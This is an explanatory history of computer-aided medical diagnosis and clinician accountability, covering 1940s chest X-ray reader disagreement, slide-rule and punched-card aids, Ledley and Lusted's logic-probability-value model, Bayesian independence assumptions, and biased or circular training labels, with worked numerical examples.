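# Computer-Aided Diagnosis and Accountability to Clinicians, from the 1950s to Today

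## Computer-aided diagnosis, and why it was proposed

In computer-aided diagnosis, a program uses a patient's data to suggest, rank or detect possible diseases and gives the result to a clinician. The data may be symptoms, blood test results or an image. The output may be a ranked list of diseases, a probability, or a mark over a suspicious patch on a mammogram (an X-ray of the breast). Radiologists often reserve the abbreviation CAD for programs that work on images, but the broader sense covers any program that helps a doctor get from a patient's findings to a conclusion.

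Physicians and engineers began to build diagnostic aids in the early 1950s, at first out of plastic strips and punched cards. They worried that medicine already held more facts than a doctor could remember and combine, and that doctors' judgments were unreliable. In a series of experiments in the late 1940s, experts looking at the same chest X-rays had disagreed with one another and, some months later, with their own earlier readings. Those experiments made a good case for giving doctors help, but they also raised a problem for anyone who wants a doctor to check the machine, because doctors make errors too.

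### What "accountable to clinicians" can mean

Suppose a program reads a chest X-ray and reports tuberculosis, but the doctor in charge thinks the shadow is an old scar. She may want to inspect the program's reasoning to see which shadow it picked out and what rule or past cases connect that shadow with tuberculosis. She may want to override the program by entering her own diagnosis. If she does and the patient later proves to have tuberculosis, she may be held responsible by the patient and perhaps by a court. If the program makes the same mistake with patient after patient, she may want to hold its maker accountable for explaining the fault, correcting it and paying for any harm it has done.

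People often treat these four as one thing, but any of them can be present without the others. A doctor may be able to reject a program's answer with one keystroke even if nobody can read how the program works. A program may print every rule it used in a clinic where no one has time to read them. A doctor can also bear the whole blame for a conclusion she had no means of examining, which is the combination doctors have the best reason to object to.

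Clinicians can demand inspection, override and an answer from the maker, and these three together make up accountability to clinicians in the strict sense. Responsibility is different because others demand it of the clinician. It is usually the argument for the other three, because whoever must answer for a decision ought to have the means to check it. This is a strong argument about fairness, but it does not show whether patients do better. An override helps only when the program is wrong and the doctor is right, and it does harm when the doctor is wrong and the program is right.

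### The arithmetic of a diagnosis

A doctor whose patient has a cough, a fever and weight loss usually draws up a differential diagnosis, a list of diseases that could explain the findings, and narrows it with further evidence. She should rank the diseases partly by their base rates, meaning how common each one is among the patients she sees, whatever their symptoms. Tuberculosis should rank higher for a patient from a crowded hostel with a recent outbreak than for one from a suburb that has not had a case for years.

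Scoring a doctor or a program requires a reference diagnosis, which is treated as correct and may come from surgery, an autopsy or a panel of experts. The two measures of performance are sensitivity, the share of diseased patients correctly flagged, and specificity, the share of healthy patients correctly cleared.

If a reader of chest films has a sensitivity of 70 percent and a specificity of 98 percent, and 50 of the 1,000 people he screens have tuberculosis, he flags 35 of the 50 and misses 15. He also wrongly flags 19 of the 950 healthy people, so 35 of the 54 people he flags, or 65 percent, have the disease. If the disease is ten times rarer, with 50 cases among 10,000 people, the same reader with the same skill still finds 35 cases but wrongly flags 199 healthy people. Because of the lower base rate, only 15 percent of the people he flags have the disease.

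The reader's error rate in this example also depends on which people are counted. Among the first 1,000 people, he makes 34 mistakes, an error rate of 3.4 percent, but he misses 30 percent of the people with tuberculosis. Both figures are correct, and much of the confusion about how often doctors err comes from quoting one where the other belongs.

### Five readers and 1,256 chests

By the mid-1940s public health services were X-raying whole populations for tuberculosis, often on small, cheap film. The United States Veterans Administration kept at least two chest images of every soldier and wanted to know which type of film was best for detecting cases. In *Errors and fallibility in radiology*, the historian Lysen (2023) traces how this practical question turned into a crisis of confidence in the people reading the films.

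The investigators X-rayed about 1,200 people, the entire population of a Veterans Administration institution, by four methods: on 35-mm film, on small stereoscopic film, on a 14-by-17-inch paper negative, and on the usual hospital celluloid film, also 14 by 17 inches. Five radiologists and chest specialists read all four sets independently. They had met beforehand to agree on terms and try out a common method, so inconsistent terminology can explain only part of the results. Two to three months after finishing, they read the celluloid films again.

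The team published its results in 1947 in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*. Its statistician, Yerushalmy (1947), analyzed the data further in *Statistical Problems in Assessing Methods of Medical Diagnosis*. No type of film proved better than another at finding cases, but the readers differed. On the celluloid films, one reader called 56 of the 1,256 chests positive, and another called 100.

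One reader, labeled N in the study, shows how such variation can mislead. He found 59 positives on celluloid, then failed to diagnose tuberculosis in 27 percent of the corresponding 35-mm films, 30 percent of the stereoscopic ones and 24 percent of the paper negatives. But on his first pass through the celluloid, he had also missed 22 percent of the cases he called positive on his second pass. Much of what looked like a defect in the cheaper films therefore came from his own inconsistent reading.

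Yerushalmy recognised that the study had no reference diagnosis. To compare the tests he needed to know who was positive, but he could find that out only by using one of the tests, which he called a vicious circle. He therefore pooled the readings. Five readers each read four films per person, giving 20 readings, and he counted as positive the 62 people with 11 or more positive readings. For those people, each of the three cheaper films was read as positive 259 times out of a possible 310, and the celluloid film 250 times. He acknowledged that the cut-off of 11 was arbitrary, but a cut-off of six gave much the same comparison.

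His table also shows how often the readers disagreed. Only 21 people had a positive reading from every reader on every film. Another 171 had between one and five positive readings out of 20, so at least one reading found a suspicious shadow where most found none.

Yerushalmy then tried a simple model of the misses. Suppose that 21 lesions are so plain that nobody overlooks them, and that for the other 41 each reader has the same chance, 0.276, of missing the lesion on any film. The expected number of people with exactly *k* positive readings out of 20 is then

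41 × C(20, *k*) × 0.724^*k* × 0.276^(20 − *k*),

where C(20, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* readings from 20. For *k* = 15 he calculated 7.9 people, and the study had 9. Over the range from 11 to 19 the fit was tolerable (p = 0.18). A tolerable fit on 41 cases proves little by itself. Still, it gives a plausible picture of expert error, in which everyone finds the obvious disease and each reader misses the subtle disease rather more than a quarter of the time.

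In 1949 Henry Garland, a radiologist at the University of California in San Francisco, published a follow-up to the 1947 study. Lysen summarizes the two reports as finding that readers differed from one another in about 30 percent of cases and from their own earlier readings in about 20 percent. The readers cannot have disagreed about tuberculosis on 30 percent of all the films, because only 262 of the 1,256 people in the 1947 study (21 percent) received even one positive reading out of 20. Garland's later account applies the 30 percent to films that showed disease. Experienced radiologists missed about 30 percent of those films and saw disease in about 2 percent of the films that did not show it. These rates match the worked example, in which the reader misses almost a third of the people who are sick and is wrong about 3 or 4 percent of everyone.

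Investigators in Denmark and the Netherlands repeated the work almost at once, and many later reports found variation of a similar size. Even when a group of highly experienced radiologists read and reread one set of survey films, their disagreement did not shrink. A 1949 study of coal miners in south Wales found that readers could not agree on which films were normal and which showed pneumoconiosis, the dust disease of the lungs, at the stage that entitled a miner to compensation. By 1958 an international congress on mass radiography had a separate section on observer error, with papers from Brazil, Finland, Romania and Poland.

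Not everyone thought the results disgraced the profession. Weber, head of the federal Tuberculosis Control Division, pointed out in his editorial *Evaluating Roentgenographic Techniques* (1947) that the lesions in question were subtle and very small, and held that chest X-rays compared well with any other diagnostic method. He considered radiology lucky that it could measure its errors. His defence has considerable merit, because a film is a stable record that any number of people can read twice, while a physical examination leaves no comparable record. Garland himself, looking back in 1959, listed studies in which doctors had disagreed about emphysema, malnutrition in children, electrocardiograms and red blood cell counts.

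The readers had only a film, as they would in mass screening. A doctor in a clinic can also take a history, order another test and see the patient again next week, and Yerushalmy stressed that repeated observation of this kind lowers the chance of error. The 30 percent figure therefore applies less to an ordinary consultation than it appears to. The studies also measured agreement about shadows, since "positive" meant X-ray evidence suggestive of tuberculosis, not proven disease. Even with these qualifications, they showed observer variability, the disagreement between doctors reading the same material or between one doctor's first and second readings. After 1949 it was hard to treat an expert's reading as the standard for judging everything else.

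### The human remedy: a second reader

The obvious solution was to have two people read each film independently. Weber's editorial relayed that suggestion in 1947, and Yerushalmy's *Problems in Radiological Interpretation* (1949) recommended it for every small survey film.

Suppose a second reader, as skilled as the one in the worked example, checks the same films, and everyone whom either reader flags is recalled. If the two made their errors independently, they would miss four or five of the 50 people with tuberculosis, where one reader missed 15. False alarms among the 950 healthy people would rise from 19 to about 38. Real readers would gain less, because a lesion hidden behind a rib is hard for both to see. Yerushalmy still found in a 1950 study that a second reading reduced errors, and he reasoned that it paid for itself because a missed case of tuberculosis cost far more than an extra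 look at a film. Studies in several countries mostly supported his conclusions.

Few services adopted dual reading. In 1955 two British radiologists complained in *The Lancet* that their country was still neglecting the main conclusion of nearly nine years of research. Denmark was an exception. *Dual reading as a routine procedure in mass radiography* (Danish Tuberculosis Index, 1955) reported on 431,550 films of adults in 12 counties. The county's chief physician read each film first, and a central reader then read it independently. So the method was workable on a national scale, at least for a centrally organised campaign.

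Lysen offers several reasons why others held back from double reading, and acknowledges that they are partly speculative. Double reading nearly doubled the work. Cheaper readers could have offset the cost, and there was some evidence that they could do the job. The Dutch tuberculosis researcher W. R. Griep reported in 1955 that two inexperienced readers together could match two experienced ones. But radiologists saw interpreting films as work for a medical specialist, and they resisted handing it to staff without a medical degree, many of whom would have been women. Griep wondered whether his female readers flagged too many films out of timidity, but he based this theory on a test of five people.

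Lysen gives most weight to the fact that radiologists were already consulting each other about hard cases in ways the experiments did not capture. The statistics of double reading assume two independent readings. Researchers at Britain's National Coal Board proposed in 1960 that one medical officer should read each film twice and another once, but they found that doctors remembered the doubtful films even months later. They turned to joint discussion, which seemed to reduce inconsistency better than separate readings did, and "conference reading" of uncertain films gradually became part of the routine.

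The cost of labour has lasted best of these explanations. A 2018 review again found double reading beneficial and again warned about the working hours. Because of this cost, advocates of computer-aided detection began in the 1990s to present it as an affordable substitute for the second radiologist. The substitution saves money but changes the relation between the two readers. A doctor can ask a colleague what she saw, argue with her, and expect her to stand by her opinion afterwards. Whether a doctor can do any of that with a program depends on how its makers built it and what the law requires of them.

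### Slide rules and punched cards

The first aids to reach doctors were for memory rather than for reading films. In about 1953 Firmin Nash, a London chest physician, built a prototype of the logoscope, a slide rule for differential diagnosis. In *Differential Diagnosis*, Nash (1954) objected that books and card indexes store facts by the page, which limits the doctor to the author's arrangement. He wanted doctors to be able to recombine groups of facts at will.

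*Slide Rule Aid for Doctors* (1957), a newspaper report in The Press, describes a frame about 24 inches long, with 340 categories of disease down one side and a window running its length. The doctor chose a strip for each of the patient's symptoms and slid up to six of them side by side behind the window. The strips were marked with black lines, and the device suggested a diagnosis where the lines on all the strips joined up, according to the museum entry for RACGP's *Nash logoscope*, a 1970s model in the collection of the Australian college of general practitioners. With strips for cough, fever and weight loss, an unbroken line would point to a disease that can cause all three.

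Each strip in effect lists the diseases in which a symptom occurs, and the unbroken lines mark the diseases common to every list. The method is good for reminding doctors of possible diseases but poor for ranking them. Because a line either continues or breaks, there is no obvious way to include the base rate of each disease, and a rare disease that fits looks just like a common one. One misleading or wrongly recorded symptom can also break the line for the patient's actual disease.

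Over the years, Nash changed what the strips represented, which affected how the device could help a doctor. In the version of about 1962, described on the Science Museum Group's *Nash Logoscope Mark III* page, each strip stood for a disease, and the symptoms ran along the side. The doctor picked out the diseases he already suspected and looked for the best match. He could use it to test his ideas, but not to discover a disease he hadn't thought of. The strips of the Science Museum's *Nash Logoscope 82E, Nottingham, England, 1972-1975* carried symptoms again.

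Nash expected the logoscope to earn at most a limited place in teaching and practice, and he did not want doctors to rely on it instead of their reading, experience or judgment. It does rather well by the four meanings of accountability. The doctor could see every line that led to a suggestion, could ignore the suggestion, and remained responsible for the diagnosis. But he could see only that the lines met, and had to trust Nash's reasons for drawing a line for one disease and none for another. Any later program that shows its rules but not where they came from has the same gap. Few doctors tried the logoscope. Devices that mechanise diagnosis "have not usually caught on", according to the entry for the Science Museum Group's *Prototype logoscope, an aid to differential diagnosis in ‘slide rule’ form*, although the later logoscope sold well in Japan.

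Punched cards were another way to sort diseases by their findings. François Paycha in France described a diagnostic system of this kind in 1955, and in 1958 Martin Lipkin and J. D. Hardy in the United States published one for diseases of the blood. Lipkin and Hardy sorted their cards with needles, a common office technique of the time. Each disease has a card with a row of holes along its edge, one for each possible finding. If the disease produces a finding, the maker clips that hole open into a notch. A doctor whose patient has an enlarged spleen pushes a needle through the hole for that finding and lifts the needle. The cards for diseases that enlarge the spleen drop out because they are notched there. She repeats this on the fallen cards with the next finding, until a few diseases remain.

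The cards work on the same principle as the logoscope, but without the limit of six symptoms. The doctor can also see which needle removed which disease, and can go back if she doubts a finding. Three years later, in *Digital Computer as Aid to Differential Diagnosis*, Lipkin, Engle and colleagues (1961) used a computer to compare the characteristics of 20 blood diseases with the data of 49 hospital patients. Their reason was similar to Nash's, in that medical information was growing fast and doctors had trouble remembering and correlating it.

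None of these aids addressed the problem that Garland and Yerushalmy had uncovered, because the doctor still had to supply the finding. If two doctors disagreed on whether the spleen was enlarged, they would get two different lists from the same pack. A few people tried to improve the reading itself. In 1954 the radiologist Gwilym Lodwick devised a way to code the pattern of a tumour as ones and zeros, so that someone without medical training could read it off. An attempt to build a machine that would separate normal from abnormal chest films ended without success in 1956. Lee Lusted, who had been a volunteer reader in one of Garland and Yerushalmy's experiments while training as a radiologist, followed both efforts with interest. He and the engineer Robert Ledley later recast diagnosis as a problem in logic and probability.

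### A short chronology

| Date | Development |
|---|---|
| 1947–1949 | Yerushalmy, Garland and their colleagues measure disagreement among readers of chest X-rays |
| c. 1953–1958 | Nash, Paycha, and Lipkin and Hardy devise slide rules and card systems for differential diagnosis |
| 1959 | Ledley and Lusted publish their model of diagnostic reasoning |
| 1961 | Lipkin and colleagues apply a digital computer to blood diseases |
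| 1970s | Programs reason from statistics on past patients or from a knowledge base, a store of rules or disease descriptions |
| 1990s | Advocates of computer-aided detection offer it as a cheaper form of double reading; in 1998 the United States Food and Drug Administration approves it for clinical use |
| 2010s | Developers train neural networks on large collections of medical images |
| 2020s | General-purpose language models accept a case history in ordinary prose and return a differential diagnosis with reasons |

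## The theory of 1959: logic, probability and the doctor's values

In *Reasoning foundations of medical diagnosis*, Ledley and Lusted (1959) set out a theory that starts after the film has been read, with findings the doctor has accepted. They divided the rest of the doctor's work into three tasks and proposed a method for each. They proposed symbolic logic for working out which diseases the findings allow, probability theory for estimating how likely each one is, and value theory for choosing a treatment by weighing what each outcome would be worth. Value theory is the mathematics of choosing between actions whose results are uncertain.

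The paper appeared in *Science* in July 1959, when few clinicians knew any of this mathematics. Forty years later Fieschi and Gouvernet, two medical computing specialists in Marseille, ranked it as the most important article in the field from before 1960 and praised it as a piece of teaching, in *Reasoning Foundations of Medical Diagnosis Revisited*. Newspaper coverage at the time was more excitable, and the New York Post ran the headline "Dr. Univac Wanted in Surgery", a reference to a well-known early computer, according to History of Information's *Robert Ledley Begins Expert Systems for Medical Diagnosis*. Ledley and Lusted told journalists that computers would aid physicians rather than replace them, and that the work would be hard because so much medical information is not numerical. Ledley and Lusted (1959) were just as careful with engineers in *The Use of Electronic Computers to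 Aid in Medical Diagnosis*, a companion paper published in the Proceedings of the IRE in November, where they acknowledged that few people had reported any studies and that the methods still needed trying under practical conditions.

### Ruling out the impossible

The logical part of the theory rests on one formula:

E → (G → f)

E stands for medical knowledge, G for the patient's findings and f for the diagnosis, and each arrow means "if … then". The formula means that if the medical knowledge is true, then a patient with these findings has this diagnosis. The doctor supplies E and G, and the task is to find f.

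Two diseases and two symptoms are enough to show how it works. Each of the four is either present or absent, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 combinations. Suppose that E consists of these rules:

- A patient with disease 2 always has symptom 1.
- A patient with disease 1 alone always has symptom 2.
- A patient with disease 2 alone never has symptom 2.
- A patient with either symptom has at least one of the diseases.

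The last rule means that a patient with neither disease has no symptoms, which rules out three of the four combinations for such patients. Two combinations remain for patients with only disease 1, because symptom 1 may be present or absent. One remains for patients with only disease 2, who have symptom 1 but not symptom 2. Two remain for patients with both diseases. Medical knowledge therefore rules out ten of the 16 combinations before anyone examines a patient.

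The patient's findings rule out more combinations. If the patient has symptom 2 alone, the only combination left is disease 1 alone, which is the diagnosis. If the patient has symptom 1 alone, two combinations are left, disease 2 alone and both diseases together. The diagnosis f is then "disease 2, with or without disease 1", and logic alone cannot narrow it further. A vaguer answer, such as "at least one of the diseases", would also satisfy the formula, so the doctor wants the narrowest f that follows from what she knows.

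Lipkin and Hardy's needle did something similar. Ledley and Lusted also allowed the answer to be a combination of diseases, whereas a pack with one card per disease treats each as a separate candidate. Fieschi and Gouvernet point out that Ledley and Lusted thought most diagnostic errors came from leaving out a disease the doctor should have considered. A method that lists everything compatible with E protects well against such omissions.

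It protects her only as far as E is complete and true. If one patient in 50 with disease 2 has no symptom 1, the first rule is false, and the method will rule out the correct diagnosis for that patient as impossible. Most statements in a medical textbook have exceptions and are qualified with "usually" or "often", and for those the doctor needs probabilities.

### Ranking what remains

Ledley and Lusted illustrated the next step with an invented population of 1,000 patients. Of these, 910 have neither disease, 50 have disease 1 alone, 25 have disease 2 alone and 15 have both. All 25 patients with disease 2 alone have symptom 1 without symptom 2, as the rules require, and so do ten of the 15 with both diseases.

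| Patient's diseases | Patients per 1,000 | Of these, with symptom 1 alone |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 910 | 0 |
| Disease 1 alone | 50 | 0 |
| Disease 2 alone | 25 | 25 |
| Both | 15 | 10 |

A patient with symptom 1 alone is therefore one of 35 people, of whom 25 have disease 2 alone and 10 have both diseases. The probability of disease 2 alone is 25/35, or 5/7, and the probability of both diseases is 10/35, or 2/7.

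She could get the same answer from Bayes' formula, which starts from the base rate of each diagnosis, P(f), and the share of patients with that diagnosis who have the findings, P(G | f):

P(f | G) = P(f) × P(G | f) ÷ [the sum of P(f) × P(G | f) over all the possible diagnoses]

For disease 2 alone, the base rate is 0.025 and every patient has the findings, so the product is 0.025. For both diseases together, the base rate is 0.015 and two-thirds of the patients have the findings, which gives 0.010. Dividing 0.025 by the total of 0.035 gives 5/7 again.

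The formula is useful because doctors learn from textbooks how often a disease causes each symptom, which is P(G | f), but to make a diagnosis they need the probability of the disease given the symptoms. Calculating that also requires the base rates, meaning how common each disease is among patients at the doctor's own clinic, and a textbook can't supply those.

### Choosing a treatment

A diagnosis with a probability of 5/7 still leaves the doctor to decide what to do. In Ledley and Lusted's example, treatment 1 cures 90 percent of patients who have disease 2 alone and 30 percent of those who have both diseases. Treatment 2 cures 10 percent and 100 percent. The expected share of cures for a patient with symptom 1 alone is

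treatment 1: (5/7 × 0.9) + (2/7 × 0.3) = 51/70

treatment 2: (5/7 × 0.1) + (2/7 × 1.0) = 25/70

Treatment 1 is twice as good, at 73 percent against 36 percent.

Ledley and Lusted's figures describe a single clinic. Suppose a second clinic sees only five patients per 1,000 with disease 2 alone, and everything else is the same, including the 15 with both diseases. Fifteen people now have symptom 1 alone, and only five of them have disease 2 alone. The same finding now leads to the other treatment under the same rules.

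| For a patient with symptom 1 alone | First clinic | Second clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of disease 2 alone | 5/7 (71%) | 1/3 (33%) |
| Expected cures with treatment 1 | 73% | 50% |
| Expected cures with treatment 2 | 36% | 70% |

The treatments are equally good when the probability of disease 2 alone is 7/15, or about 47 percent. If ten patients in every 1,000 have both diseases and show symptom 1 alone, the clinic reaches that point when between eight and nine patients per 1,000 have disease 2 alone. A doctor could not tell from the patient's chart which side of that point her clinic is on. If she used the first clinic's figures at the second, her reasoning would be faultless, but she would cure 50 percent of these patients when she could have cured 70 percent.

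Ledley and Lusted also considered the doctor who does not know how likely each disease is. According to Fieschi and Gouvernet, they suggested borrowing the maximin principle from game theory and choosing the strategy with the best worst case, mixing the treatments if necessary. With the figures above, a doctor would give treatment 1 to 60 percent of these patients, chosen at random, and treatment 2 to the rest. She would then expect to cure 58 percent of them, regardless of how many had disease 2 alone and how many had both diseases. She would probably struggle to explain this method to a patient, but it does show how much the base rates would help her. Knowing them would raise her expected cures from 58 to 73 percent in the first clinic and to 70 percent in the second.

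The calculation so far has valued all cures equally. If treatment 2 is an operation that leaves the patient with a permanent weakness, a doctor might judge a cure by surgery to be worth only 0.7 of a cure by tablets. In the second clinic treatment 2 then scores 0.7 × 0.70 = 0.49, just below treatment 1's 0.50, so treatment 1 is again the better choice. The computer can multiply by 0.7 but cannot derive that number from the medical facts. Ledley and Lusted left such value judgements to the doctor. Many people today would want the patient to make them, and the arithmetic is the same either way.

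### What the doctor controls

The doctor also decides what goes into the calculation, starting with whether a symptom is present. This protects her judgement, but it also makes the calculation subject to the observer variability that Yerushalmy had measured, and one doubtful finding can change the result considerably.

Homer Warner, a cardiologist in Utah, was the first to apply the method on a large scale. In 1961 Warner, Toronto and colleagues described a program for diagnosing congenital heart disease in *A Mathematical Approach to Medical Diagnosis*. A doctor ticked off symptoms on a sheet, a clerk punched them onto a card, and the computer printed every diagnosis with a probability above 1 percent. One adult patient's symptoms included orthopnea (breathlessness when lying flat). The program gave a probability of 0.83 to isolated pulmonary stenosis, a narrowing of the outflow from the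 heart to the lungs, which surgeons later confirmed. Without the orthopnea, the probability would have been 0.97.

Warner and colleagues wanted only the most objective symptoms on the list, even if that meant losing detail. They suspected that five of their 50 items (easy fatigue, orthopnea, chest pain, repeated chest infections and fainting) harmed the program's diagnoses as often as they helped. All five are reported by the patient rather than measured by a doctor. Dropping them would make the program's input more reliable but would also remove much of what the patient has to say.

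Ledley and Lusted also insisted that base rates are local and that the doctor must keep them current, because they change with the season, the district and the kind of patient she sees. They treated how often a disease produces a symptom as stable medical knowledge that every doctor could share. Warner and colleagues divided the figures in their table in the same way. The incidence of each disease and the patients' ages might vary between laboratories, but the other figures should stay constant.

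This division fits the national computer network that Ledley and Lusted also hoped for, which would collect data from clinics and analyse them in bulk. The network could pool symptom frequencies from the whole country, while each clinic supplied its own base rates. But symptom frequencies are less stable than the theory requires. Warner's figures came partly from 1,035 patients whose doctors had referred them for cardiac catheterization, a test in which a doctor threads a tube into the heart. If family doctors refer children with a heart defect mainly when they turn blue, blueness will appear more common with that defect in the laboratory's data than it is in the town. Referral therefore changes symptom frequencies as well as base rates, and later programs did lose accuracy when they were moved between hospitals.

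When the doctor disagrees with the result in the small example, she can find out why. She may doubt that symptom 2 is really absent, know of an exception to a rule, think the base rate is out of date, or value the operation differently. She can change that one entry and see whether the treatment changes. This is better than only being able to reject the result, because it makes her reasons as open to inspection as the program's workings. Such checking gets harder as the program grows. Warner's table had 50 symptoms and 33 diagnostic categories (one of them a normal heart), which makes 1,650 symptom frequencies. A cardiologist could read them all, but some of the frequencies for rare defects were estimates the team had reasoned out from the nature of the defect, and she would have had no records to check them against.

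### The missing numbers

A more realistic system might cover 300 diseases and 400 symptoms. If each can be present or absent, there are 2^700 combinations, a number with 211 digits. No computer will ever list them all, but in the logical stage it can avoid this by applying one rule at a time. Probability is harder because every figure has to come from patients. Just ten symptoms can form 1,024 patterns, so a hospital with records of 500 patients with a disease would average less than one patient for every two patterns. With 400 symptoms, almost none of the patterns will ever occur in anyone.

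Later programmers mostly simplified the problem by assuming that, among patients with the same disease, each symptom occurs independently of the others. If 60 percent of patients with a disease have a fever and 50 percent have a cough, the program calculates that 30 percent have both. It then needs only one figure for each symptom in each disease, or 120,000 figures for the larger system, which is a lot of work but feasible. Fever and cough may still tend to occur together in the clinic as a whole, because influenza causes both, but the program assumes that among influenza patients a fever makes a cough no more likely.

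Warner and colleagues used this shortcut and understood its main danger, counting the same evidence twice. Suppose that two diseases are equally common, and that a symptom occurs in 80 percent of patients with the first and 20 percent of patients with the second. The probability that a patient with the symptom has the first disease is 0.80. If the list contains the symptom twice under different names, the program multiplies 0.8 by 0.8 and 0.2 by 0.2. The probability rises to 0.64/(0.64 + 0.04), or 0.94, even though the doctor has learned nothing new. Because the same patients had both clubbing of the fingers and severe cyanosis (blue skin from lack of oxygen), Warner and colleagues did not list the two separately.

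Few pairs of symptoms overlap so completely that a careful doctor can notice the overlap and remove one. Warner and colleagues still argued that, given a correct table and accurate observations, the program's probabilities would be correct, so any test of its predictions would test the table, not the equation. This claim is too strong, because the independence assumption is part of the equation, and a table that records symptoms one at a time cannot show which ones occur together, however accurate each entry is.

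Researchers disagreed about how much dependence between symptoms mattered in practice. Rogers, Ryack and Moeller (1979), in *Computer-Aided Medical Diagnosis*, reviewed 58 tested systems for the United States Navy, which wanted help for the medical corpsmen on its submarines, and found that 60 percent used Bayes' formula. They cite Norusis and Jacquez, who argued in 1975 that even small dependencies between symptoms substantially increase the number of wrong diagnoses. They also cite Croft, who ran ten statistical methods on the same data in 1972 and found a difference in accuracy of 13 percent, which he thought was minor compared with the effect of other factors. *A diagnostic method that uses causal knowledge and linear programming in the application of Bayes' formula* states that assuming independence gives acceptable accuracy in some fields of medicine but not in others.

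Part of the disagreement is about what a program is for. Double counting often leaves the leading disease in first place and only exaggerates its lead, so a program scored on its top answer can still do well. A program that feeds a treatment decision must get the probability itself right. In the example above, lengthening the list was enough to raise the probability from 0.80 to 0.94, which would lead a surgeon who operates only when she is 90 percent sure to operate instead of waiting.

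Warner and colleagues also assumed that a patient has only one of the listed diseases. Ledley and Lusted had not, and their whole treatment problem concerns patients who have two. For the heart, Warner gave common combinations of defects their own lines in the table. That works for a few dozen categories, but 300 diseases form 44,850 pairs. The assumption is also weakest where a doctor most needs help, because, as *A diagnostic method that uses causal knowledge* points out, she is most likely to seek a consultation for complicated patients with several diseases.

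Charniak (1983), in *The Bayesian Basis of Common Sense Medical Diagnosis*, reported that most people working on artificial intelligence in medicine had rejected Bayesian statistics, because in its pure form it needed an impossible number of figures, which could be avoided only by making "absurd" assumptions of independence. According to Fieschi and Gouvernet, from about 1975 to 1985 the field mostly used symbols and rules instead of quantities, which meant concentrating on the first of Ledley and Lusted's three tasks.

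Researchers who returned to probability tried to assume less. *A probabilistic reformulation of the Quick Medical Reference System* describes QMR-DT, a version of a large program for internal medicine. Its designers kept the assumption that findings are independent, which they knew was false in some cases, but let a patient have any number of diseases. To avoid needing a separate figure for every combination of diseases, they assumed that each disease has its own independent chance of causing a finding. If one disease causes a fever in 60 percent of patients and another in 50 percent, a patient with both has no fever only when neither disease causes one. The chance of that is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, so the model predicts a fever in 80 percent of such patients. The designers planned to test the model first and then fix whichever assumptions did the most damage.

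Fieschi and Gouvernet think another limit of the 1959 model was the most important. The model takes in all the symptoms at once, whereas a doctor chooses her second question based on the answer to the first. They attribute this partly to the computers of the time, which processed cards in batches and could not exchange questions and answers with a user. Ledley and Lusted were at least aware of the problem, since their companion paper lists help in choosing what to do at each stage of testing as a possible benefit.

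### Wrong diagnoses in the deck

Ledley and Lusted told doctors how to start collecting the missing numbers without waiting for a computer. The doctor would record each past patient's symptoms and diagnoses on an edge-notched card. To find out which diseases symptom 1 alone indicates in her own clinic, she would sort out the cards that have it and count how many list each disease. This gives her local base rates, which she can keep current by adding cards.

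Later studies mostly favored records over memory. Rogers and colleagues describe a 1972 study of abdominal pain by Leaper and others, in which 91.1 percent of a program's diagnoses were correct when it used figures from medical records, and 82.2 percent when it used clinicians' estimates. Birk and others found 84 percent with records and less than 70 percent with estimates. Gustafson and others, however, found that doctors' estimates did as well as records and cost less to collect.

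But records can be wrong, and Ledley and Lusted warned that only verified diagnoses should go into the deck, because a wrong diagnosis on a card would help to produce further wrong diagnoses. Suppose that the doctor in the second clinic starts with the first clinic's deck, which has 35 cards with symptom 1 alone, 25 of them for disease 2 alone. Among every 1,000 of her own patients, 15 have symptom 1 alone, and only five of those have disease 2 alone. If she verifies every case before adding it, the deck will slowly come to reflect her own patients. If she instead records whichever diagnosis the deck makes most likely, all 15 go in as disease 2 alone.

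| Local patients added | Probability of disease 2 alone, verified cards | Probability of disease 2 alone, unverified cards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 71% | 71% |
| 1,000 | 60% | 80% |
| 3,000 | 50% | 88% |
| 5,000 | 45% | 91% |

The true figure in her clinic is 33 percent. With verified cards, the deck's figure falls below 47 percent after the fifth thousand, and she switches to the better treatment. She would have switched much sooner if she had discarded the first clinic's cards. If the cards are unverified, she becomes steadily surer of the wrong answer, and the deck looks more impressive every year because it contains more cases. She might still notice the problem by following up her patients: according to the original deck, treatment 1 should cure 73 percent of them, but she would see it cure 50 percent.

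Rogers and colleagues described the benign version of this loop. They wrote that a system becomes "dynamic and self-correcting" when it learns from the validated diagnosis of each new patient. Warner and colleagues planned to have the computer recalculate its table in this way. They were well placed to do so because catheterization or surgery nearly always established what was wrong with their patients' hearts.

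Most of medicine lacks this advantage, and relying on verified cases can also bias the sample. Suppose that surgeons in the first clinic confirm the diagnosis in all ten patients who have both diseases, because those patients get worse and need operations, but in only five of the 25 who have disease 2 alone, because the other 20 recover and are not investigated further. A doctor who files only verified cases now has five cards for disease 2 alone and ten for both. Although every card is correct, the deck is identical to one from the second clinic, so she chooses treatment 2, which cures 36 percent of her patients, when treatment 1 would have cured 73 percent. The verified cases therefore also have to be a fair sample of the patients she sees, but the easiest diagnoses to verify often come from the sickest patients.

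Developers of neural networks face the same problem on a larger scale. A network for reading chest X-rays learns from images labeled, for example, "pneumonia" or "normal". Nobody can operate on hundreds of thousands of patients to check, so developers often take the labels from radiologists' original reports, which record what the radiologists thought. They often use another program to extract the labels from the text.

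The reader in the earlier tuberculosis example flagged 54 people, but only 35 of them were among the 50 who had the disease. If developers use his reports as the labels, a program that finds exactly those 50 people will match only 35 of his 54 positive labels and appear to have a sensitivity of 65 percent. A program that reproduced all his mistakes would score 100 percent. Developers can reduce this problem by having several experts label each film, as Yerushalmy did when he pooled 20 readings, but this removes only the errors that the experts do not share.

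Once such a program is in use, the training data can become circular again. If a radiologist writes her reports with the program's marks in front of her, and developers train the next version on those reports, some of the labels will be the old program's opinions, signed by her. The same can happen when a language model drafts the note that states the diagnosis. In both cases the doctor's agreement looks like independent confirmation, although she may only have let the program's answer stand.

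A doctor who kept her cases on a deck of cards could deal with a mistake by removing the card. In a trained network, the effect of a wrong label is spread across its numerical settings, so its makers usually have to correct the labels and train it again. Ledley and Lusted could ask the doctor to verify each diagnosis and keep the base rates current because she collected the cases herself. With a program trained elsewhere, she can do little more than ask the makers which patients the labels came from and how the labels were checked.

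## Published arguments over how much judgement to hand over

Ledley and Lusted wanted the computer to do the arithmetic and the doctor to make the observations and value judgements. Between the 1950s and about 1990, some other writers argued that a formula should prevail over a doctor who disagreed with it, while others thought that certain decisions should not be given to a program, however well it performed.

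### Too many facts and too few doctors

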